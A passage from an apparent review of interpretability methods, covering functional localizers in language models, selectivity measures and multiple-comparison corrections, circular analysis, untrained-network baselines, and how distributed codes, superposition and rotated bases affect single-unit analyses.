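The most obvious weakness of the social localizer is that it has only ten stories per condition. At that sample size, a unit with no preference has a 1% chance of a t above about 2.55. In a model with 131,072 units, about 1,300 would exceed that threshold by chance, enough to fill the list of selected units. A unit with a true d′ of 1, a substantial preference, would have a t of only about 2.2 on average and would fall below the threshold more often than not. The same unit would have a t of about 7 with 100 stories per condition, and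 about 11 with the 240 inputs of the language localizer.

Ten stories are enough for brain scans, where researchers look for whole regions in roughly known places, which gives them some protection against noise. In a language model, researchers don't know in advance roughly where the units will be. AlKhamissi and colleagues noticed that their theory-of-mind units were scattered more widely across the layers than the others, and suggested that the small number of stories was the reason.

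Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On Emergent Social World Models* by using a language model to write 1,400 new stimuli, 100 for each condition. They based the stimuli on four kinds of brain experiment, concerning false beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral judgement. They wanted to know whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatics, which covers the understanding of irony, deceit and other meanings beyond the literal words.

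Some of the stimuli are very well matched. In one story, a player means to offer another player half of 20 euros, but a glitch reduces the offer to 1 euro and the other player rejects it. The target question asks what the second player believes about the offer, and the control question asks how much money that player ends up with. Both questions use the same story word for word, so a unit can't score well by responding to people, money or misunderstandings in general.

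Tsvilodub and colleagues also made the selection stricter. They kept only units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1% of the total. For their control, they took the same number of units from among those closest to zero difference, which avoids the ambiguity about the bottom units in the previous study. Where a localizer had several target and control sets, they tried a second score as well:

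m_i = the smallest t_i over all pairs of one target set and one control set.

A unit with t-values of 6, 4 and 0.5 on three such pairs gets a score of 0.5, the lowest of the three. This scoring excludes units that respond to a quirk of one control set, but it made no clear difference to the ablation results.

The researchers removed the units from 20 models and tested each model on tasks it could do better than chance. Across all models and localizers, removing the theory-of-mind units harmed performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics, with estimated effects of 0.25 and 0.30. Removing control units, which showed no preference for social stories, did about three quarters as much harm. The differences between the two effects were statistically credible but small, at 0.06 on theory of mind and 0.07 on pragmatics. If the estimates are in log-odds, the usual scale for this type of statistical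 model, a difference of 0.06 is about 1.4 percentage points at an accuracy of 60%.

The advantage over the control came mainly from the localizers for false beliefs and economic games. The localizer for communicative intentions had no advantage, even on pragmatics, which it seemed best suited to. It was also unclear whether the selected units were specific to social reasoning. Removing them had a similar effect on a task that only requires tracking where objects are, and the extra harm to pragmatics compared with general language tests was too uncertain to count as a difference.

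Tsvilodub and colleagues found a consistent effect where Jamaa and colleagues found none, so more and better stimuli helped. But the effect was still tiny compared with the language localizer's, so the number of stories can't be the whole explanation. It also can't explain why the mathematics localizer failed, since that localizer already had 100 problems in each condition.

### Controls, block outputs and spread-out codes

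For mathematics, the control condition is more likely to be at fault. The hard problems contain larger numbers than the easy ones, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would score highly without doing any arithmetic. The contrast also assumes that harder problems produce larger activations, as they do in the brain's multiple demand network. But a transformer performs the same sequence of operations on every token, however hard the problem is, so there is no obvious reason for its activations to be larger for 187 − 129 than for 9 − 4. Both problems may use the same subtraction units to the same extent, in which case comparing them would cancel out the units the researcher is looking for.

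Comparing arithmetic with another activity would avoid this but introduce other differences. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks, which would at least make it harder for a single irrelevant property to dominate the ranking.

They also question whether the output of a block is the right place to look. Each block adds to a running total, so a unit's activation after block 20 mixes contributions from all 20 blocks. A unit inside a block may do the relevant computation, and its result may be spread over many numbers by the time it reaches the total. Setting one of those numbers to zero also deletes whatever earlier blocks had stored there for other purposes. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the parts inside the blocks separately, they found a division that was not visible in the block outputs. Agreement mostly involved units in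 the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, while several rules that link distant words mostly involved the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

If a model encodes social or mathematical content in combinations of many units, each unit will differ only slightly between the conditions. The top 1% of units would then carry little more of the content than any other 1%, which fits the finding that ablating selected units and ablating random ones often did similar damage. The models could still have specialised units for these abilities. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, estimated causal effects with attribution patching on 46 tasks and found largely separate neurons for formal, physical and social reasoning. They studied neurons in the feed-forward layers of larger models, so the difference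 in results could come from the scoring method, the choice of unit or the models themselves.

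## Turning scores into a list of units

Every method so far produces one score per unit. To support a claim such as "these units are selective for faces", a researcher has to put the scores on a comparable scale, set a cut-off, allow for the number of units tested and check the chosen units on new inputs. Pezeshki and colleagues applied their cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.7 to raw variances and differences, so the cut-offs suit only networks like theirs.

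### Why raw cut-offs do not transfer

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For these units, a fixed cut-off on raw activations depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. If a unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, the network's output stays the same for every input, but the unit's activations become ten times larger and their variance a hundred times larger. A relative activity of 0.08 becomes 0.8 and passes the 2013 test.

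Four common measures avoid this problem. The face selectivity index, or FSI, is usually the common selectivity index applied to faces:

FSI = (F − N) / (F + N),

where F is the unit's mean activation on faces and N its mean on other images. A unit that responds twice as strongly to faces scores 1/3. The index needs activations that are never negative, since a unit with F = 0.3 and N = −0.2 would score 5. The second and third are d′, the difference of means in units of the typical spread, and the t-test, which converts t into the probability of so large a difference if the unit had no preference.

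The rank-sum test uses only the order of the activations. Suppose a unit gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on three faces and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three other images. Ranked from lowest to highest, the faces are 3rd, 4th and 6th, so their ranks sum to 13. Subtracting 6, the smallest possible sum, leaves 7, which is the number of face–other pairs, out of nine, in which the face has the higher activation. The test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the unit had no preference. The result would be the same if the 0.9 were 90, so one extreme activation can't dominate the result.

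| Measure | All activations × 10 | All activations + 1 | More images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative activity | × 10 | No change | No systematic change |
| Variance | × 100 | No change | No systematic change |
| FSI | No change | Moves towards 0 | No systematic change |
| d′ | No change | No change | Little systematic change |
| t | No change | No change | Grows if there is a true difference |
| Rank-sum significance | No change | No change | Grows if there is a true difference |

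The names of these measures are not standard. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) use the formula for d′ but call the result a face selectivity index. A score of 0.3 on their index means a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, whereas the same score on the index above means that the response to faces is almost twice as strong.

### Cut-offs, top lists and many tests

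A cut-off can return any number of units, including none, depending on the network. Selecting a fixed number or percentage always gives a list of the same length, even if no unit has a preference. For example, the localizers in language models return 1,310 units from LLaMA-3-8B whether or not the contrast is a good one, so without a further test the list shows only which units ranked highest.

Because t grows with the number of images, the same significance cut-off can select quite different units. To reach p < 0.001 in a two-sided t-test, a unit needs a d′ of about 1.1 with 20 images in each group, 0.33 with 200 and 0.10 with 2,000. Requiring a minimum effect size as well avoids this.

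The number of units tested also matters, as it did for the localizer with ten stories. Of the 43,264 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, about 43 would reach p < 0.001 by chance if none had a preference, and about half of those would appear to favour faces. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so an overall rate of 5% requires p < 0.0000012 for each unit. This threshold makes even one false entry unlikely, but it misses many units with moderate preferences.

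Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) is less strict and limits the expected share of false entries on the list, usually to 5%. The standard procedure sorts the m units by p-value and keeps the first k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/m. If the list contains 1,000 of the 43,264 units, the p-value cut-off is about 0.0012. FDR control is sensible when a few wrong units would do little harm, as in a later experiment that removes the whole group.

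### Four measures on one network

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared the four measures on the same network and images. The network was a version of the image classifier VGG-16 trained jointly to recognise faces and categorise objects. They chose it because it was known to contain a distinct set of face-specific kernels whose removal selectively impairs face recognition. A kernel is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so each kernel has many units, one per position.

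Lado and Dobs counted a unit as face-selective if it met one of these conditions:

- an FSI above 0.3;
- a d′ above 0.65;
- a rank-sum test with p < 0.001 in favour of faces over all other classes;
- a significant t-test against each of the other categories separately, with FDR correction at 5%.

Across five layers, FSI selected up to 20% of units, while none of the other measures selected more than 3%. When Lado and Dobs combined the activations of each kernel's units into one number, d′ selected the most, up to 35% of kernels. Combining them by the mean gave fewer selective kernels than using the maximum or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Selectivity was clearly higher in deeper layers only when measured with FSI.

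Much of the disagreement probably comes from spread, which FSI ignores. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for 4% of faces and 2% of other images, and 0 for the rest. Its FSI is 0.33, so it passes, but its d′ is only 0.12. Averaging over positions reduces the spread. If a kernel had 196 such units that varied independently, their mean would have a d′ 14 times larger, about 1.7, but the same FSI. Units in a real kernel do not vary independently, so the gain would be smaller, but averaging may explain why d′ selected so many kernels and so few units.

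Lado and Dobs then ranked the kernels of the last convolutional layer by the effect of removing them, and compared this ranking with the selectivity scores. FSI came closest, with a rank correlation of −0.29 (presumably negative because rank 1 went to the most important kernel), so the two rankings share only about 8% of their variance. The other three measures agreed with each other but not with FSI or the removal ranking. FSI, which selected the most units and involved no significance test, was therefore a poor guide to what the network used, but a better one than the other three measures.

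For a second comparison, Lado and Dobs took 96 kernels chosen by each measure and trained a linear classifier to identify 100 people from the kernels' activations. The accuracy was very similar for all four measures, and they conclude that the measures capture comparable information about faces. However, this layer of VGG-16 has only 512 kernels, and almost any 96 of them might identify people about as well. Lado and Dobs do not report the accuracy of 96 random kernels, which would test this possibility.

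### The best of many noisy units

A unit's score depends on which images the researcher chose, so it is noisy even if the network always gives the same activation for the same image. Suppose 10,000 units have no preference for faces, and a researcher tests each on 50 faces and 50 other images. If the activations are roughly normal, the measured d′ varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about √(2/50) = 0.2. The largest of the 10,000 values is typically about 0.8. About eight units exceed the cut-off of 0.65, even though their scores on new images would average 0.

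Units with true preferences also look better than they are. If the true values of d′ are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of τ, and the noise has a standard deviation of s, then on average

true d′ = measured d′ × τ² / (τ² + s²).

If τ and s are both 0.2, a unit that scores 0.8 has an expected true value of 0.4. Using more images reduces s, which brings the expected true value closer to the score.

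Choosing the best scores inflates them greatly when there are very few inputs. If a researcher compared five sentences about a concept with five others, the best of 100,000 neurons with no preference for the concept would typically have a d′ of about 6. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for single neurons in language models that were selective for concepts such as Paris or a piano. In a representative model, the selected neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences used to select them and about 2 on held-out sentences. Several concepts scored lower than the meaningless pseudo-concepts used as a baseline. A d′ of 2 is still a strong preference, so some of the neurons were probably selective, but most of the apparent selectivity came from choosing the best scores.

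Neuroscientists call this mistake circular analysis or "double dipping". Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), with brain scans of people who judged objects as animate or inanimate in one task and as pleasant or unpleasant in the other. They used all the data to select brain locations whose activity differed between any two conditions, then trained a decoder on half of the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The decoder identified both the task and the object's category with more than 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected the locations without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the brain scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the object's category, which was still well above chance.

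Separating training from test data had not helped, because the researchers had already used the test data to choose the locations. Correcting for multiple tests is not enough either. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a region that was equally active in conditions A and B, and located it by comparing A with condition D, correcting properly for the number of locations. The selected region still appeared significantly more active in A than in B in 20 of 100 runs, when a correct test would have given about 5. The selection had favoured locations where noise raised the activity in A.

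Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. The distortion may be small or affect only a minor result, so they do not think the main claims of all 57 papers were wrong. They recommend selecting on one part of the data and measuring on another. A researcher who uses cross-validation, which repeats the split many times, must also repeat the selection each time.

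### When the selection rule decides the result

A held-out check shows that a score is repeatable, but not that the scoring rule selects for the right property. Neuroscientists have found neurons that respond most to a particular number and less to numbers on either side of it. Wu and colleagues looked for similar neurons in 17 language models using prompts of the form "The number is 17", with numbers from 1 to 40. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, all the top neurons were monotonic, meaning their activity kept rising or kept falling as the number increased.

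Selecting neurons by their correlation with the number is likely to miss bell-shaped ones. A neuron whose activity peaks at 20 and falls off equally on both sides has a correlation of almost zero with the number, however precisely it follows it. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve predicted their activity on held-out numbers, they found bell-shaped neurons in every model. They counted a neuron as bell-shaped only if the quadratic curve explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line. These neurons made up between 13% and 43% of the top 30 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but at most 10% in the Qwen models, though the exact shares also depend on the 15-point cut-off.

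A neuron might also respond to particular digits instead of the quantity they stand for. To check, Wu and colleagues took each neuron with a bell-shaped response curve and compared its responses to numbers written as digits ("17") and as words ("seventeen"). In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation between the two response curves averaged 0.59 to 0.70, and between 73% and 83% of the neurons had a correlation above 0.5. In Qwen models, the average correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.64.

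Correlations of 0.6 or 0.7 would be much more convincing if those for random neurons in the first three families were not already between 0.30 and 0.51. Something other than a special sensitivity to quantity must therefore make responses to the two formats similar. One possibility is how often each number appears in text, since small numbers are common both as digits and as words. The bell-shaped neurons exceeded the random baseline by a large margin in Phi but only modestly in Ministral, a Mistral model. Wu and colleagues suggest using quantities that are not written as symbols.

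Pictures of dots can be used to test whether a unit responds to number, but more dots usually cover more area, so the unit may be responding to area instead. Nasr and colleagues showed a trained image classifier 336 pictures with between 1 and 30 dots, in three styles that controlled for size, area, density and shape. They counted a unit as number-selective if the number of dots had a significant effect on its activation (p < 0.01) and neither the style nor its interaction with number did. They found 3,601 such units out of 37,632, or 9.6%.

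Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with 20 pictures for each combination of number and style, instead of 7, and the share fell to about 2%. With 80 pictures, it fell to zero. They conclude that the original result came from testing too many units with too few pictures, and that the network had no sense of number.

That explanation is incomplete. If the test's assumptions hold, about 1% of units without any preference reach p < 0.01, whether there are 336 pictures or 3,000. Chance would account for about 376 units, not 3,601. A better explanation is that the rule also requires style to have no significant effect. With few pictures, the test misses small effects of style, so many units pass. With more pictures, it detects smaller effects, and even a unit that responds strongly to number fails if dot size matters slightly. Setting a maximum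 size for the effect of style would have avoided this.

Units can satisfy the rule, however. Zhang and Wu trained the same kind of network to report the number of dots, and about 60% of its units still passed with 100 pictures per combination. The units in the original classifier probably responded to a mixture of number and appearance. Even the network trained on numbers relied partly on appearance. It classified 95.6% of new pictures correctly when they came from the same source as the training pictures, but only 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size. Testing units on new inputs is a much stronger check if those inputs also change the cues a unit might be using.

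### Selective units without any training

Zhang and Wu also gave the original 336 pictures to a network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units counted as number-selective, more than in the trained network. A network with random weights is a useful baseline because it has the same structure as the trained network but hasn't learned anything.

Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in untrained networks. They gave AlexNet random weights 100 times and compared its responses to 200 pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other classes (rank-sum test, p < 0.001). The team did not correct for the number of units tested, but at most about 22 should pass by chance.

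These units also responded more strongly to four sets of new faces, including photographs from other collections and computer-generated faces, so selection bias does not explain them either. In one network with 465 such units, a classifier trained on their activations told faces from other objects in new pictures almost as well as one that used the entire layer.

Random weights can produce real selectivity because each unit computes an arbitrary function of the image. If faces resemble one another more than they resemble chairs, many of these functions will have slightly different average values for faces and chairs, and a few out of tens of thousands will separate the two well. Baek and colleagues found evidence for this when they looked for units selective for each of 1,000 object classes. They found such units for only 39 classes, and classes whose images formed tighter clusters in the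 network's responses tended to have more of them (correlation 0.59).

Of the three claims from the beginning (response, readability and use), only the first two can hold for a unit in a random network. The unit can respond to faces, and someone can read the presence of a face from its activation, but the network has learned nothing and has no task for which it could use the unit. Selectivity alone is therefore no evidence that training taught a network about faces. A held-out test does not change this, because the unit's preference is real and would also appear on new inputs.

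The effect of training depends on what the researcher measures. When Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on photographs with added face images, it had fewer face-selective units than untrained networks, but those units had a higher average d′ and the classifier detected faces better. Training on photographs without recognisable faces lowered all three. A researcher who only counted units would conclude that learning about faces had made the network less selective for them. Lado and Dobs also found that, from the middle layers onward, the selectivity measures agreed with each other more in a trained network than in an untrained one.

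Learning can also increase the number of number-sensitive units. In *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (2018), a network trained without labels had 23 such units before learning and 62 afterwards. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021), the trained and untrained networks differed in how their units responded. Number-selective units in the untrained network mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers, and their average responses varied more than in the trained network.

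*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans, without correction for many tests, found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The proposed test applies the whole method to B networks with random weights as well as to the trained one, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

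With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a convincing result needs more random networks. The score can be the number of selective units, their average d′ or any other summary, but the researcher should choose it in advance because the results for AlexNet would depend on the choice.

The paper applies the test to probes that predict whether a film review is positive from the activations of the language model BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. The other layers may still carry the information, because the test measures only what training added. Much of the information is already available in the representation of each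 word, and random layers pass it on.

Random weights are one baseline for testing whether learning matters, but using them still involves choices. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) reports that the convention for normalising activations affects whether untrained networks predict activity in the brain's first visual area better than trained ones do. A researcher can also randomise one block of the network at a time or use a partly trained network. To test whether the contrast between input sets matters at all, a researcher can shuffle the input labels, as in the relabelled grammar control.

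Units that are selective after training are not necessarily the ones that were selective before it. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, followed individual units through training. They started with a network that had learned to recognise objects but not numbers, and trained it to report how many dots a picture contained. Of the units in the final layer before the output that were selective for number at the start, only 2.9% kept the same preferred number, 17% switched to a different number, and 80% stopped being selective.

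Removing the units that had kept their preference left accuracy at 99.7%, while keeping only those units reduced it to 25%, where guessing would give 11%. Since these units made up about 0.2% of the layer, removing an equally small random group might not have lowered accuracy either. The change in the units' preferences is better evidence that training built new number units instead of relying on the old ones.

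## When a concept does not line up with single units

The variance criterion and the paired-difference criterion both score one unit at a time, so they produce useful lists only if each kind of content has its own units. The same is true of task variance and contrast localizers. If faces and digits share most of their units, many units will change a little with both, and no list of units will separate the two.

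### Distributed coding, mixed selectivity and superposition

A feature has a distributed code if many units each carry part of it. A single unit has mixed selectivity if it responds to several different variables. Many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques behave this way, as de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) note in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. In artificial networks, this is usually called polysemanticity, mainly when a unit responds to seemingly unrelated things.

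Superposition is one possible cause of polysemantic units. It occurs when a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Suppose two units have to represent three features, x, y and z. The network can give them directions 120° apart:

x: (1, 0), y: (−0.5, 0.87), z: (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds the results. If only x is present, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1 for x and −0.5 for y and z. A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, which makes all three readings correct. If x and y are both present at that strength, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present at that strength, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

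Two features in two units need not interfere, even if both units carry both features. But no rotation can give three features, x, y and z, a coordinate each, because two units provide only two coordinates, so some of the features interfere when they occur together. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on the inner workings of neural networks, this sparsity lets a model determine which features produced a given set of activations.

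### Two signals in two units

Suppose a signal a varies only in task A and a signal b only in task B. Each has a variance of 1 in its own task and stays at 0 in the other. Two units carry

u₁ = (a + b)/√2 and u₂ = (a − b)/√2.

In task A, b is constant, so each unit's variance is half that of a, or 0.5. In task B, it is also 0.5. The fractional task variance, the difference between the two variances divided by their sum, is 0 for both units, so both appear to serve the two tasks equally.

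Rotating the axes by 45° gives two new coordinates:

(u₁ + u₂)/√2 = a and (u₂ − u₁)/√2 = −b.

The first new coordinate has a fractional task variance of 1 and the second has −1, so the rotation separates the signals completely. Ablating single units would not have revealed this separation, because setting u₁ to 0 halves the recovered a in task A and the recovered b in task B, which harms both tasks equally. Setting the first new coordinate to 0 removes a and leaves b unchanged.

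If a unit carries a cos θ + b sin θ, its fractional task variance is cos²θ − sin²θ, or cos 2θ. This score falls from 1 at 0° to 0.5 at 30° and 0 at 45°, although the signals are equally separable at every angle.

A rotation cannot always put each signal on its own axis. Suppose the network writes a along (1, 0) and b along (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart. The units then carry u₁ = a + 0.5b and u₂ = 0.87b. Rotations preserve angles, so none can make the two directions perpendicular. A more general linear map can separate the signals, because b = u₂/0.87 and a = u₁ − 0.58u₂. The network writes a along (1, 0), but the weights that read it are (1, −0.58). Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, make this distinction between writing and reading directions for concepts in vision networks and point out that many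 earlier methods ignored it.

### Testing reorderings, rotations and linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned these possibilities into a series of tests. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q and split the result into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and a residual for everything else. They allow Q progressively more freedom:

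- A reordering only sorts existing units into the blocks.
- A rotation can mix units but preserves lengths and angles.
- A bounded linear map can also stretch and skew the space. A limit on its condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest, rules out extreme distortions.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two linear read-outs. One had to produce the correct responses for task A from block A alone, and the other had to do the same for task B from block B. This training ensures only that each block is pushed to carry enough information for its own task. A block may also carry information the other task needs, so removing it tests whether the two tasks are actually separated.

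The researchers started each search from the units with the highest and lowest fractional task variance, and initialized the linear map with the learned rotation. Because further training sometimes made the separation worse, they kept the version that did best on an approximate measure of selective damage. Selecting the version this way favours high scores, though the final test used 500 new trials per task.

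The test sets one block to zero at every time step, maps the activations back and measures accuracy on both tasks. The double-dissociation index is

DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop).

For example, Saha and colleagues trained ten networks to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. Accuracy was about 87% for both. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 51% for motion and 84% for colour. Removing the colour block reduced it to 56% for colour and 85% for motion. Subtracting the larger unintended drop (0.036) from the smaller intended drop (0.314) gives an index of about 0.28. A network reduced to guessing on the intended task would score at most 0.37, because guessing is right half the time.

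These results required the linear map, since single units and rotations scored close to zero at every block size tried. Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted motion strength. It explained 77% of the variance, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not depend on it.

They then returned to the question that Yang and colleagues had left open, whether tanh networks have specialised parts. They trained networks with 256 units on 11 of the same kinds of task and compared an Anti task with a simple decision. In the softplus network, 74% of units had a fractional task variance above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh network. The double-dissociation scores were:

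| Decomposition | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, sorted by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned reordering of the tanh units reached only 0.08, so a poor ranking does not fully explain why single units failed. This supports Driscoll and colleagues' suggestion that such networks have specialised parts that do not line up with units. In the softplus network, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation. Since every rotation is also a linear map, the search did not always find the best solution.

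Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough map could separate any two tasks by trying pairs that share a computation, such as a decision with and without a delay. Even with the most favourable settings, the linear map scored at most 0.052 in the softplus networks and 0.002 in the tanh networks. In the motion and colour networks, maps trained on the correct answers scored 0.261, compared with averages of 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching. The separation therefore depends on structure in the network, although a researcher has to name the two functions before looking for it.

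### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same three kinds of map to trained vision and language models. Their abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments used retrieval. The results show that two kinds of information can be retrieved from different blocks, not that the model needs each block for a different function.

For vision, they combined 800 photographs with 800 painting styles. They trained a content block to give similar activations for the same scene in different styles, and a style block to do so for different scenes in the same style. The test set combined 100 new scenes with 100 new styles. For each picture, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style and how many shared its content. In the image classifier Swin-Base, style matches were 16.1 times as common in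 the style block as in the content block, and content matches were 5.3 times as common in the content block as in the style block. With a rotation, these ratios were 7.2 and 2.6. With a reordering of the units, they were 1.1 and 1.0, so reordering barely separated style from content.

Most other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNet family had ratios close to 1 for nearly every map. Shuffling the content and style labels also brought the ratios for Swin-Base close to 1. An attempt to separate a picture's exact content from its category failed, as it should, because the exact content determines the category.

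For language, the pairs were paraphrases, which share a meaning, and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. Saha and colleagues tested how accurately the grammar block and the meaning block each retrieved a sentence with the same structure. They scored the grammar block's advantage as the difference between the two accuracies divided by the grammar block's accuracy, so 0 means no advantage. In the language model GPT-2 XL, the reordering scored 0, the rotation 0.85 and the linear map 0.95. The corresponding scores for retrieving paraphrases were 0, 0.48 and 0.79. The grammar result is more persuasive because shared words could make paraphrases easier to match, while the sentences with the same structure had few words in common.

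### Why the choice of axes matters

If a layer fed only into linear calculations, a researcher could rotate its activations and reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing any output. Single units would then have no special status. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) makes this argument, concluding that one neuron carries no significant information if the representation is rotation-invariant.

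The choice of axes matters when a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If a researcher first rotates (1, −1) by 45° to (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses the term "privileged basis" for the directions that such a function singles out, and presents a tool for testing whether activations cluster around them.

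Separately trained networks also tend to have similar axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that units in image classifiers trained from different random starting weights match each other better than randomly rotated axes do. De Varda and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 language models. They matched each unit in one model to the most strongly correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. It averaged 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation, and was higher with the original units in all 12 pairs. When they matched units to points in the human language areas, rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. These differences are consistent but small, and the best possible rotation did considerably better than the original axes.

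Where activations are measured makes a much larger difference. The feed-forward part of a transformer block computes a wide inner layer, applies a nonlinear function to it and mixes the results into a smaller output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, meaning small sets of units that reproduce the behaviour when every other unit is held at its average value. Circuits made of inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made of the outputs.

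With a better estimate of each neuron's influence, about 200 inner neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Reproducing it with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express activations as rarely active features, took about as many. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the outputs of blocks, which adds to the doubts about localizers that search those outputs.

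### Shared words that look like mixed concepts

Some units that seem to mix concepts may respond to a simpler property that the inputs share. A neuron that is active for both a financial bank and a river bank may represent the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tests this by crossing two factors: whether two sentences use the same word, and whether the word has the same meaning. The study compares inner-neuron activations for 407 ambiguous words in nine language models.

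In every model, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. Ait Hou and Hwa measured the effect of word form by dividing this kind of difference by the gap in similarity between pairs that shared both word and meaning and pairs that shared neither. In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, consistent with the model gradually resolving which meaning applies.

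Fewer than 1% of neurons strongly distinguished two senses of a word (d′ above 2). Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of such neurons in GPT-2 with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text worse. They used 53 words and 142 neurons per group.

| Neurons replaced | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
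| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Similar for both senses | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The gap between the two changes averaged 1.59 for the selective groups, compared with 0.24 for neurons that responded similarly to both senses and 0.32 for random neurons. Most of the 1.59 comes from sense B. The effect of the sense-A neurons is less convincing, because replacing random neurons changed perplexity on sense A slightly more, and in the opposite direction.

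Word form explains only part of the apparent mixing. Correcting for it reclassified 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa consider this a lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 clearest word detectors per word.

A neuron's contribution to the output can also show what its inputs have in common. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the word "John". They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

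### How far small groups of neurons go

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of inner neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing the six greatly changed the model's predictions after "an", with a median KL divergence of 4.99 (0 means no change). Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues instead removed all the neurons in those layers except the six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. The median KL divergence was then 0.053.

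The code is partly distributed even within this small group. With the rest of those layers still removed, taking out any one of the six made almost no further difference, because the others could compensate. A researcher who tested them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none mattered. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron was enough to disrupt the prediction.

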